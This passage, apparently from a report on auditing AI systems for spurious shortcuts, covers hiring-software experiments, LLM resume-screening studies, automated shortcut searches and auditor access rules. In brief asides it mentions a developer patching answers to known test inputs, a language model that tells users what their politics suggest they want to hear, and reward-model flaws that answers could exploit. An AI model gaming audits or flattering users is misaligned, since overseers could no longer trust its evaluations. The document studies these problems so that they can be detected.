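| Headscarf on the actress | Much less neurotic |
| Darker video of a Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
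| Changes to the sound | Little effect |

The edited clips are better evidence than the actress's performances. Even a skilled actress can't repeat an answer exactly, so her voice or expression could explain some of the differences in scores between outfits. Several takes in the same outfit would show how much the scores vary without a change of clothes. An edited clip keeps the same face, words and voice, although the editing may leave traces. Replacing one plain wall with another would control for those traces.

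Neither account gives the size of the changes in points, so the experiment shows that a background can change a score but not how often it would change who gets the job. The small effect of sound is also hard to interpret. An employer would want a small effect if the journalists changed only the sound quality, but it would be alarming if they changed what the applicants said, because the developers say the software analyzes voice and language as well as gestures and facial expressions.

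### Is a bookshelf relevant?

Retorio replied that, as in a normal job interview, "these factors are taken into account for the assessment", according to Inverse. Whether the factors are relevant depends on what the software is supposed to measure. In MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found* (2021), Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger said that the software assists people and is "not an automatic filter". That reply is about how much harm a bad score does.

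Retorio is right that people react to backgrounds in normal interviews. *Virtual first impressions* (Cook, Thompson and Ross) found that video backgrounds affected how trustworthy and competent people seemed. *How different backgrounds in video interviews can bias evaluations of applicants* (Basch, Roulin and colleagues, 2024) studied 222 people in Germany, using backgrounds that included signs of an applicant's affiliation with Islam. The second study also shows why an employer might not want software to copy people's reactions.

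The reply also fits the way the company built its model. According to a Retorio white paper, more than 2,500 people rated the personalities of people in short video clips, and the model learned to predict their ratings. If the raters thought that people in front of bookshelves looked conscientious, the model could have learned to use bookshelves, and the correlation might even hold for new raters. Retorio's product page, *Video recruitment done right*, says that the software measures how applicants "come across", not how they see themselves. If the task is to predict a stranger's first impression, a bookshelf is arguably a legitimate cue.

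But the product page also makes claims that are hard to reconcile with the experiment. It says that the model analyzes visible behavior, that the software removes the biases caused by gut feelings, and that only factors within the applicant's control affect the results. A bookshelf isn't behavior, and although applicants can choose their background to some extent, they may need their glasses, and a cheap camera may darken their video. The page also says that the software doesn't discriminate by religion, yet a headscarf changed the actress's score. The page is undated, so some of these claims may be newer than the experiment.

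The white paper doesn't treat every human reaction as legitimate either. The developers adjusted the ratings when they found differences in the averages due to group membership, and they write that perfect agreement with the raters would carry stereotypes into the model. The company would therefore have to explain why it corrects some of the raters' reactions but keeps their reaction to a bookshelf. The headscarf shows how difficult it is to decide which reactions to correct. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, argue that companies such as Retorio wrongly treat race and gender as separate attributes that they can remove from a system. Their paper relies on marketing material, not tests of the software.

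Employers probably care more about job performance than first impressions. The white paper cites research in which other people's personality ratings predicted performance, but it doesn't test whether Retorio's own scores do. Its claim of 90% accuracy means the model's predictions differ from the human ratings by 10% on average. If most people's ratings fell between 2.7 and 3.3, a program that returned 3 for everyone would do about as well. The white paper also reports an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, of 0.53 to 0.62. This suggests the model distinguishes between people, but the correlation only measures agreement with strangers who watched a clip.

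The company's fairness test wouldn't have found the problem, because it compared average scores across ethnic groups, ages and sexes in a collection of over 100,000 pictures. A bookshelf could raise everyone's score by the same amount without changing the differences between groups. For the same reason, a legally required bias audit that compares selection rates between groups could miss it.

Retorio's defense therefore works for a product that predicts first impressions. To defend a product that measures personality or predicts job performance, the company would need evidence that people with bookshelves behind them are more conscientious or better at their jobs.

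### Four steps for testing stability

Rhea, Markey and colleagues avoided much of this dispute in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (2022) by testing assumptions built into the products. They audited Humantic AI and Crystal, which predict applicants' personalities from their resumes or LinkedIn profiles. Employers can use the scores to rank applicants.

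The researchers bought subscriptions for about $3,000 and ran their tests between November 2020 and September 2021. After a week, Humantic AI noticed and offered to collaborate. The team declined to stay independent, and so gave up possible access to the training data and the model. The researchers had no evidence that the company changed its software in response, but couldn't rule this out.

The audit had four steps:

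1. Find out how employers use the software, what it accepts and what it returns.
2. List the changes that shouldn't affect the scores if the product works as its vendor assumes.
3. Collect realistic applications and make two versions of each that differ in only one of these ways.
4. Run both versions through the software and compare the scores.

The second step is the most important. For example, both products let employers rank an applicant scored from a resume against one scored from a LinkedIn profile. That ranking makes sense only if the source doesn't affect the score much. The researchers could therefore test that assumption without deciding whether personality tests belong in hiring.

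They recruited 94 people, of whom 89 supplied resumes and 92 supplied LinkedIn profiles. The participants were 26 years old on average, and none was over 40, so the results may not apply to older applicants with longer resumes.

Both products score four traits from the DiSC test: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness (which Humantic AI calls "calculativeness"). Humantic AI also scores the Big Five. According to DiSC's website, the test is not recommended for screening job applicants.

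### The thresholds and the correction for many tests

To compare two sets of scores, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets put the applicants in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of applicants and d is the difference between an applicant's two ranks. If two of five applicants with adjacent ranks swap places and the other three keep theirs, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.90.

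The researchers treated a correlation of 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as desirable, following a textbook on psychological testing that sets these standards for decisions about individuals. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.90 means that about 14% of applicants in the top half on one version fall into the bottom half on the other. At 0.95, about 10% do, so even the stricter standard allows many changes near a cutoff in the middle of the ranking.

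Correlation doesn't reveal a change that raises or lowers everyone's score by the same amount. Such a change would matter if an employer compared applicants with and without it, so the researchers also tested whether scores shifted overall. They ran 99 significance tests for Humantic AI. At the usual 5% level, about five would give false positives even if none of the changes had any effect.

The researchers used two corrections. Bonferroni divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.05 / 99, or about 0.0005. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can miss real effects in a small sample. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with

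(k / 99) × 0.05

The tenth smallest would be compared with about 0.005. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects.

### What changed the personality scores

The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations across the traits.

| Comparison | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same resume in two file formats | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Resume with and without a LinkedIn link | Not tested | 0.08–0.69 |
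| Resume and LinkedIn profile | 0.23–0.53 | 0.09–0.39 |
| Same resume twice in a row | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same resume a month later | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53–0.87 | 0.22–0.77 |

Crystal scored the same resume differently as a PDF and as plain text. Two of the four traits fell below 0.90 and none reached 0.95. The median scores hardly changed, so a comparison of averages would have hidden the problem. Humantic AI was much more consistent across file formats, but its test compared PDFs with Word documents, which may be easier because both keep the layout.

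The file format might not explain all of Crystal's changes. The researchers ran the PDFs about four months before the plain text. They dismissed timing as a cause because the text scores stayed the same throughout April 2021, but that doesn't rule out a software update between January and the end of March. Running both formats on the same day would have settled whether the format alone caused the changes.

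Adding a LinkedIn link to resumes almost completely changed how Humantic AI ranked applicants on extraversion. The correlation between the versions with and without the link was 0.08. About 47% of applicants in the top half without the link would fall into the bottom half with it, compared with 50% if the two rankings were unrelated. The median extraversion score rose from 4.14 to 6.38. Timing can't explain these changes, because the researchers ran the two versions about two weeks apart, and scores for unchanged resumes were stable over a month that included both runs.

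The team found the likely cause by submitting documents that contained only an email address. If an earlier document had paired that address with a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI returned the personality profile it had produced before. It also displayed names, photos and jobs that appeared only on LinkedIn. The software was evidently using the LinkedIn profile instead of the resume. In one case, it linked a participant's profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference.

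The problem was probably in the software that decides which text the model receives, and it isn't a shortcut in the sense of a cue that a model learned from its training data. A black-box audit tests the whole product, so it can find such faults, but it often can't show which part caused them.

Neither product gave similar scores for a person's resume and LinkedIn profile. Some difference is reasonable because the two documents contain different information, and a person might sound more outgoing on LinkedIn. But the software ranks people from both sources together, so the type of document an employer uses can raise or lower an applicant's rank. Crystal's result is particularly clear because the researchers ran both documents on the same day.

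Rhea and colleagues reported no significant overall shift in any of Crystal's scores. However, their p-value for the influence trait when comparing resumes with LinkedIn profiles was 0.0012, below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 that they set for Crystal's 20 tests. That trait may therefore have shifted, or the table may contain an error.

### Why stable scores can still be wrong

Stability is necessary because a score that changes for irrelevant reasons can't measure anything well. In classical test theory, each score is the sum of a true value and a random error. If two versions of a test are equally good, their correlation estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values. The correlation between a score and job performance then can't exceed the square root of that share:

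maximum correlation with job performance = √(correlation between the two versions)

Humantic AI's dominance scores from resumes and from LinkedIn profiles correlated at 0.09. If the two sources measured the same trait equally well, neither set of scores could correlate above 0.30 with job performance.

High stability only raises this upper limit. A program that scored applicants by the number of words in their resumes would give a resume the same score as a PDF or a plain text file, today or in a month. The classifier that detected snow would also label the same photograph "wolf" every time. A stability test can rule out reliance on whatever the auditor changed, but the score may still depend on another irrelevant cue.

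A fault can make scores more stable, as it did in Humantic AI. Once the software had linked an email address to a LinkedIn profile, it returned the same personality scores for any resume with that address, regardless of the resume's other contents. Its scores could therefore have looked perfectly stable in a test that rewrote resumes but left the email address in place. To avoid this, the researchers removed names, email addresses and other identifiers before testing the effect of file formats.

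An auditor should also change something that ought to affect the score. In the MIT Technology Review test, the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who also worked on the audit of Humantic AI and Crystal, answered interview questions by reading a German Wikipedia article aloud. Curious Thing's software gave her 6 out of 9 for English competency, down from 8.5 for a normal interview. MyInterview's software rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the people the journalists had asked to apply. A psychologist working with MyInterview said the software had taken her personality traits from her voice. The test used one person and a deliberately absurd answer, so it doesn't measure how often the products fail. However, changing only outfits and backgrounds wouldn't have revealed the problem.

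### Resume screening by language models

Some newer tools ask a large language model to judge a resume against a job description. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested six such models with 102 invented applicants for 17 occupations. They wrote each applicant's resume in five ways: as bullet points, with redundant wording, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with errors like those software makes when extracting text from a file. An automated check removed five of the 510 resumes because the rewriting might have changed the applicant's qualifications.

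The models scored each resume separately, and the researchers compared the scores of applicants for the same job. Validity is the share of pairs in which the better-qualified applicant got the higher score. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose comparison came out differently when the presentation changed.

| System | Validity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
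| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

The keyword matcher was by far the most stable of the four systems, but it recognized the better applicant no more often than chance. Its flip rate was low partly because the rewritten resumes kept many of the keywords. Still, an employer who chose a system by stability alone would pick the one that was worst at recognizing the better applicant.

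The flip rates include pairs of equally qualified applicants, where a change in order may do little harm. These made up 51 of the 255 pairs. Each pair appeared in at most four comparisons, so these 51 account for at most 204 of the Llama model's 296 flips. At least 92 flips therefore involved applicants with different qualifications, and some of these will have corrected a mistake.

Chen and Xiao tested only small open models from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current models. They also don't report how often a comparison flipped when a model rescored an unchanged resume. If the models' answers vary from run to run, some of the flips weren't caused by presentation.

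*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) changed both relevant and irrelevant features of resumes. It tested four language models on 210 resumes for 14 jobs, and 15 experts checked that the differences in qualifications were realistic. The models were generally better at telling stronger qualifications from weaker ones when they gave a numerical score than when they gave a pass or fail. When they compared two resumes, their choice depended on which resume came first. The results for CLIP similarly depended on the wording of the class descriptions. An auditor therefore has to test the model with the exact question used in the employer's system.

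The order of the resumes can also mislead the auditor. Suppose a model picks the first of two equally good resumes 60% of the time, and an auditor always puts the man's resume first. The result will look like a preference for men, even if the model ignores gender. The auditor can avoid this by testing each pair in both orders. *Beyond the Name* (2026) warns that fairness audits often don't check for such effects.

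Roy and colleagues tested names associated with race and ethnicity, as well as Indian surnames associated with caste, and found little or no effect. Earlier audits they cite found racial and gender differences in other language models, so the result may not hold for other models or ways of asking.

A model can also ignore names because it isn't evaluating the applicants properly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared ratings for two irrelevant resumes, one of them stuffed with finance terms that made no sense in context. Some models rated the stuffed resume considerably higher. Such a model could treat every group equally and still reward applicants for keywords instead of experience. The model the study calls ChatGPT-fast gave both resumes low scores and described the stuffed one as satirical or incoherent.

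Removing names doesn't remove every sign of an applicant's background. *Beyond the Name* used 620 resumes that all listed the same languages, so the languages couldn't reveal the applicant's background. Models still recovered demographic information from the rest of the text at an overall rate of 0.757. The rate was 1.000 for prominent cues, so the models differed meaningfully only on fainter ones. As with the networks that could identify a hospital from an X-ray, this shows that the information is available but not that a screening model uses it. An auditor would need a counterfactual test of those cues to find out whether it does.

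## Automated searches for shortcuts in text, audio and images

The auditors of hiring software could test only the changes they had thought of, such as a bookshelf or a different file format. In the X-ray experiments, explanation tools were little help in finding cues that nobody already suspected, and clusters of attribution maps are useful only if a person recognizes what they show. Several recent methods use language models to list possible shortcuts and, in some cases, to test them.

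### How UNMASK finds candidate features

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe an automated search for shortcuts in text classifiers. Their main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The search, published in August 2026, has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without the correct answers and suggests surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
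2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the software removes duplicates.
3. The software runs the code on 5,000 examples and keeps the patterns that go along with a particular answer (the linked answer), provided the association also holds in examples it had set aside.
4. A screening test checks whether the classifier gives the linked answer too often when the pattern is present but the true answer is different.
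5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern, and the software measures how the classifier's output changes.

For MNLI, GPT-4o made 625 suggestions. Removing faulty code and duplicates left 172, and the researchers kept the ten with the highest scores for strength, frequency and precision. The first three steps concern only the data, and the last two test the classifier.

### A film review with a suspicious word

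Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the word "sequel" appeared mostly in negative training reviews. "Negative" is then the linked answer. The screening test uses positive reviews that contain the word, such as "A warm, funny sequel with a terrific cast". For a fair comparison, the control group should also consist of positive reviews.

| Positive reviews | Number | Labeled "negative" |
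|---|---|---|
| With "sequel" | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| Without "sequel" | 2,000 | 120 (6%) |

The two-proportion test divides the difference between the rates by its standard error. With p as the overall rate, 150 / 2,200 or about 0.068, this is

z = (0.15 − 0.06) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/200 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 4.8

The test is one-sided because only a higher rate of "negative" would suggest that the classifier uses the word as a sign of a bad review. UNMASK requires a p-value below 0.01, which corresponds to a z above about 2.3, so "sequel" passes easily.

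This doesn't prove that the word causes the errors. Positive reviews of sequels may be less enthusiastic than other positive reviews, or may criticize the previous film more. The last step therefore changes the text. In the MNLI experiment, the rewrites started from texts whose true label was the one linked to the word. In the sequel example, those would be negative reviews. GPT-4o might turn "A tired sequel with two good jokes" into "A tired film with two good jokes". Code then checks that the word is gone, and Qwen3-32B, which doesn't see the original label, must classify the new version as negative. GPT-4o is told not to use a synonym such as "follow-up", which would pass the code check but might leave the cue in place.

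If the classifier's probability of "negative" falls from 0.91 to 0.78, the change is −13 percentage points. UNMASK averages the change over many pairs and confirms the shortcut if the average drop exceeds 3 points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

The result would probably be different for a word like "terrible". Ravuru and Srivastava tested lists of such words on two collections of film reviews, eight lists on IMDB and five on SST-2, and confirmed none of them. They consider this correct because these words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. They also say the classifier has learned to ignore these words, which doesn't follow. A rewritten review still has to be negative, so it will usually contain other negative words, and the probability can stay high even if the classifier uses all of them. A real shortcut could escape the test in the same way if the text contains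 a second cue that has the same effect.

### Results for sentence pairs and online comments

The researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019 that are small by current standards. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Linked answer | Average drop for BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 15.0 points | Both |
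| The second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 7.4 points | Neither |

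All ten patterns passed the screening test for both models, but the rewrites confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. An auditor who stopped after the screening would have reported four shortcuts in RoBERTa that the rewrites didn't support.

The pattern in the last row had the strongest association with its answer in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava use it to show that a model does not always exploit a strong correlation. That claim is true in general, but this result is weak evidence for it. The test had only 27 pairs of texts and about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. BERT's average drop was almost as large as for negation, which was tested on 421 pairs.

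The rewrites can also change more than the pattern. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI rewrites and found that five, on a strict reading, no longer had the same correct answer. If BERT responded correctly to those changes, its probability for the linked answer would fall for a legitimate reason. With a tenth of the rewrites affected, this could lower the average by up to 10 points, which is more than several of the confirmed effects. It probably doesn't explain the patterns that the researchers confirmed only for BERT, since RoBERTa's probabilities hardly changed on the same rewrites. For shared words, independent evidence also comes from HANS, an existing test with sentence pairs that have many words in common. When the first sentence didn't imply the second, BERT was right on only 1% to 10% of pairs, depending on the type of pair.

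The second main test used CivilComments, which has about 269,000 training comments labeled toxic or not. The rewrites confirmed all ten patterns for both models. Six of the patterns contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities, and together they covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked in the data. GPT-4o's suggestions were an improvement over a simpler search for the single words most strongly associated with toxicity, which found only insults.

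Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. But an insult is arguably a good reason to call a comment toxic, so this pattern may not be spurious. The individual effects are also, if anything, overestimates, because GPT-4o removed all the patterns in a comment together. When GPT-4o removed them one at a time, the researchers confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT.

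A full UNMASK run on MNLI cost $9.54 in language model fees. To find shortcuts, it needs no access to the classifier beyond its output probabilities, but it does need labeled examples with the same artifacts as the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. It can't find shortcuts that don't fit into a line of code, such as topic or writing style.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first three steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score answers during the training of other AI systems. In one part of the benchmark, answers of more than 300 words were more likely to be the rejected ones. This finding is about the data, since they didn't test a reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examines reward models themselves and names six possible flaws that an answer could exploit to get a higher score.

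### Describing the sounds behind a decision

A line of code can't easily detect laughter in a recording, so *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, September 2026) uses models that describe sounds in words. The method needs only black-box access to the classifier. It divides each clip into segments of a tenth of a second, silences random segments and records how the output changes, much as LIME does with patches of a photograph. It then keeps the most important 10% of the clip and silences the rest.

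Six audio-language models describe what remains of 30 clips per class. A text model then condenses each model's descriptions of a class into five recurring concepts, which should be specific to that class. A concept stays on the list if it came from at least three of the six models, and a person then reviews the list.

To test the method, the researchers chose five target sounds and paired each with a sound that often accompanies it. For each pair, they trained one classifier on data where every clip of the target also contained the accompanying sound, and another on data where none did. The table shows the results for the five classifiers with a planted correlation. Recall is the average of the share of target clips recognized and the share of other clips rejected.

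| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the accompanying sound | Recall without it | Concepts on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |

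Recall fell significantly without the accompanying sound in every pair except the dog and clock, so four of the classifiers had apparently learned the shortcut. The method clearly named three of those four sounds but described the wind only as a "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to the clips to identify it.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but the test for them was easy. The clips for the other five classifiers didn't contain the accompanying sound, so the method was unlikely to name it. Only the dog and clock pair tested whether the method would leave out a sound that was present but that the classifier ignored, which matters because attribution maps often mark such cues in images. For the applause classifier without planted laughter, the method listed "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" as well as applause. The researchers think the beeps were music that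 the method had cut into short pieces, but an auditor would have to spend time finding that out.

### Agents that revise their hypotheses

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that chooses its own experiments on image models, whereas the two methods above follow fixed steps. SAIA uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code that finds real photographs with high scores, generates new pictures, edits existing ones and submits them to the audited model.

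If the agent concludes that a model recognizes teddy bears more readily in classrooms, it has to test this on ten new pictures of teddy bears in classrooms and ten of teddy bears elsewhere. If the model's scores for the two sets are too close, the agent looks for what the high-scoring pictures have in common and starts another round. In this example, the better explanation was that a child was playing with the bear. The agent could take up to ten rounds but usually stopped after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3.

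The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with 18 kinds of planted shortcuts, such as scoring buses higher when they are red. They built each model by combining an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score if the chosen feature was missing. The planted shortcuts are therefore tidier than most that a model learns by itself.

GPT-4 compared SAIA's descriptions with those of three simpler methods and judged SAIA's closer to the truth 59% to 62% of the time when the reliance was strong. A method with no advantage would get 50%. These figures compare the methods but don't measure how often SAIA was right.

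A smaller experiment on ten more models does measure how often SAIA is correct. SAIA found both features in four of the five models that responded only to two features together, such as a wooden bench on a beach. In the five models that responded to either of two features, it found both in one model and neither in three. An earlier agent that didn't check its conclusions never found both. The car classifiers could also use either of two features, the background or a second object, so SAIA could easily miss one of two interchangeable shortcuts.

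SAIA also examined existing models and concluded that YOLOv8, an object detector used in research on self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. On real photographs, the average score was 0.49 for pedestrians with a crosswalk and 0.07 for those without one. The difference is large, but as with the fire hydrants in street scenes, the setting may not account for all of it. The evidence for CLIP is less clear. Its average match with "teacher" was 0.25 in classrooms and 0.23 elsewhere, and a classroom is arguably a legitimate cue for recognizing a teacher.

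An agent may also repeat an answer memorized from its training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, some of whom also developed SAIA, built an agent to explain the internal parts of language models. Its explanations often matched those that researchers had published, but the underlying model seemed to have memorized at least one of the studies. The agent also did no better overall than a language model that read a fixed set of results once. An agent that reports a reliance on backgrounds in a famous test set like Waterbirds may also be repeating published findings. Partly to rule this out, SAIA's test included models with unusual preferences, such as a detector that favors ties worn by women, and SAIA described those models less accurately.

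### Errors in the audit software

Automated audits also depend on a lot of code, which can contain errors that change the result. In July 2026, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, published the errors they had found in their own software. It edited questions in safety benchmarks to check whether the scores changed only when they should. They describe five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example |
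|---|---|
| The edit never reaches the model | Code meant to relabel the answer options left every prompt unchanged on two benchmarks |
| The software misreads answers | It could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong |
| The scoring breaks the benchmark's rules | It counted stereotyped sentences as correct, so a score of 99% looked like fairness but meant the opposite |
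| The error margin ignores the pairing of originals and edits | Resampling them separately gave an interval 26.4 wide around an estimate of 9.5 |
| One number has two meanings | A model that didn't react to a change of demographic group could be fair, or could be guessing |

The first error was hard to notice because the researchers' check for unchanged prompts examined a different part of the program from the one that wrote the prompts, and reported that fewer than 2% were unchanged. While fixing this error, they introduced another. The new code looked for the answer only among the model's 50 most likely next words. When the answer wasn't there, the code filled in the same default every time, so rewording a question seemed to have exactly no effect. They discovered this only by looking at individual scores.

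The study tests two models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six of the researchers' quality checks, because two of the checks weren't in place yet. The evidence for the fourth failure is the weakest, since it comes from a model outside the main study and has no direct before-and-after comparison. The list of failures is also incomplete, as *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checks cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds.

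One independent example is *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026), which looked for questions with wrong official answers in a test of vision-language models. It counted the questions where all the models agreed on an answer other than the official one. An early version of the software copied official answers into the models' responses and found 12 such questions, while the corrected version found 134.

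Neither study searched for shortcuts, but the same errors could affect such a search. If an auditor's software deletes "sequel" from a review but sends the original to the classifier both times, the flip rate will be zero and the classifier will pass. The auditor can catch this by saving the exact text the classifier receives, and by running the same software on a classifier trained to rely on "sequel". If the flip rate is still zero, the software is probably at fault.

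## Auditors' access to models and what audit laws require

Developers mostly decide how much of a model outsiders can see, and even the laws that now require audits leave much of this access unspecified. The auditors of the skin-lesion classifiers could extract two models from smartphone apps, while the auditors of hiring software could only submit applications and read the scores.

### What each degree of access allows

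*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access. The table matches them with tests for shortcuts.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests for shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor submits | Counterfactual tests, external test data, LIME |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as a language model's probabilities for the next word | The same tests, but with smaller effects visible |
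| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the model without copying its parameters | Attribution maps from the model's internals, concept tests |
| White-box | The whole model, including its parameters | The same as de facto white-box, on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests | Searches for artifacts in the training data |

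Some tests, such as ranking training images by their influence on a prediction, need two kinds of access.

An auditor can't tell which cues a model uses from its training data alone, because the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, as Cen and Alur point out. Knowing the training procedure, or the model's design without its parameters, doesn't remove this uncertainty. Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor should always have at least black-box access to the finished model.

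Documentation is most useful for choosing what to test. An auditor who learns from it that all the X-rays with COVID-19 came from one collection and all the others from a second knows to check for differences between the two sources.

### The argument against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone aren't enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test inputs can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Queries also can't isolate the part of a product that causes a fault, as with Humantic AI's LinkedIn fault.

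Internal access can also provide better evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a language model gives conservative and liberal users different answers to please them. An auditor limited to queries can only collect answers and look for differences, but one with internal access can train a classifier on the model's activations to tell the two kinds of user apart. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to treat them differently.

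An auditor could use the same method to look for signs of a bookshelf in a video-interview model's activations. But the model may not use the information the classifier detects, as with gender in the face models, and the classifier may miss the cue because it is too simple.

White-box tools can also mislead, as attribution maps did when they highlighted watermarks that the models did not use. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. White-box access is better justified as a way to find possible spurious correlations, which the auditor can then test with edited inputs, as the researchers did with the horse tag.

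Much of Casper and colleagues' paper concerns general-purpose models with dangerous hidden abilities, where a single rare failure could be serious. For a classifier that screens thousands of applicants, how often a cue changes the decision may matter more, and an auditor can measure that with queries. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their access and methods, since a clean result means little to a reader who doesn't know what the auditor could test.

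### Audits as hypothesis tests

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor writes the legal or technical requirement as a quantity g(f) that must not exceed zero for the model f. A limit of 1% on the effect of video backgrounds could be

g(f) = (flip rate of f when the background changes) − 0.01

The auditor presumes either that the model complies or that it doesn't, then looks for enough evidence to reject that presumption. The choice of presumption determines who bears the burden of proof.

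Suppose an auditor presumes that a tool complies with the 1% limit, swaps the background in videos of 100 different applicants, and uses the usual 5% significance level. The tool fails only if at least four decisions change, because a tool exactly at the limit would produce three or more changes about 8% of the time. A tool with a true flip rate of 3% would pass about 65% of the time.

If the auditor instead presumes that the tool doesn't comply, the tool can't pass with 100 videos even if no decision changes, because a tool at the limit would produce no changes 37% of the time. The auditor would need about 300 pairs without a single change, as in the background tests on photographs.

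If an audit presumes that a company complies with the law, the company has little reason to provide more data, because a small sample makes a violation harder to prove. If the audit presumes a violation, the company needs the data to pass. Cen and Alur therefore see the choice of presumption as a legal decision about who should have to prove what.

The auditor has to assume something about the applicants the tool will assess. If the test videos all come from young people in bright rooms, the result may not hold for other applicants. The statistical guarantees also weaken if the auditor reuses the same videos after each repair.

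Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum but not always enough, partly because it can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues say that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything without further assumptions, and the hypothesis test makes those assumptions explicit. With enough queries, an auditor can show that swapping one background for another rarely changes decisions about a certain kind of applicant, but this is much narrower than showing that the tool has no shortcuts.

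### Secrecy and security

Developers worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets or personal data, or let someone steal the model. Cen and Alur write that the training procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial system. Some laws explicitly protect trade secrets. California's privacy law, for example, says its section on risk assessments doesn't require businesses to reveal them. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

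They propose three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical:** The auditor sends analyses to the developer's servers and receives the results without seeing the parameters. The developer can also provide a mock model and mock data, so that the auditor can prepare the tests before running them on the real ones.
- **Physical:** The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors, does on-site inspections of nuclear facilities.
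- **Legal:** Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest bind the auditor, as they do in financial auditing.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors may pose less risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. But some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters, and nobody has yet settled how to make remote access both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

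Auditors could run many shortcut tests without receiving a copy of the model. For example, a developer could let an auditor upload 1,000 X-rays, then send back an attribution map for each. The auditor would still need some assurance that the maps came from the model the hospital will use.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

*Outsider Oversight* reviews evidence from other industries on whether it matters who pays for an audit. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors produced more accurate reports when they were paid from a common fund instead of by the companies they audited. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

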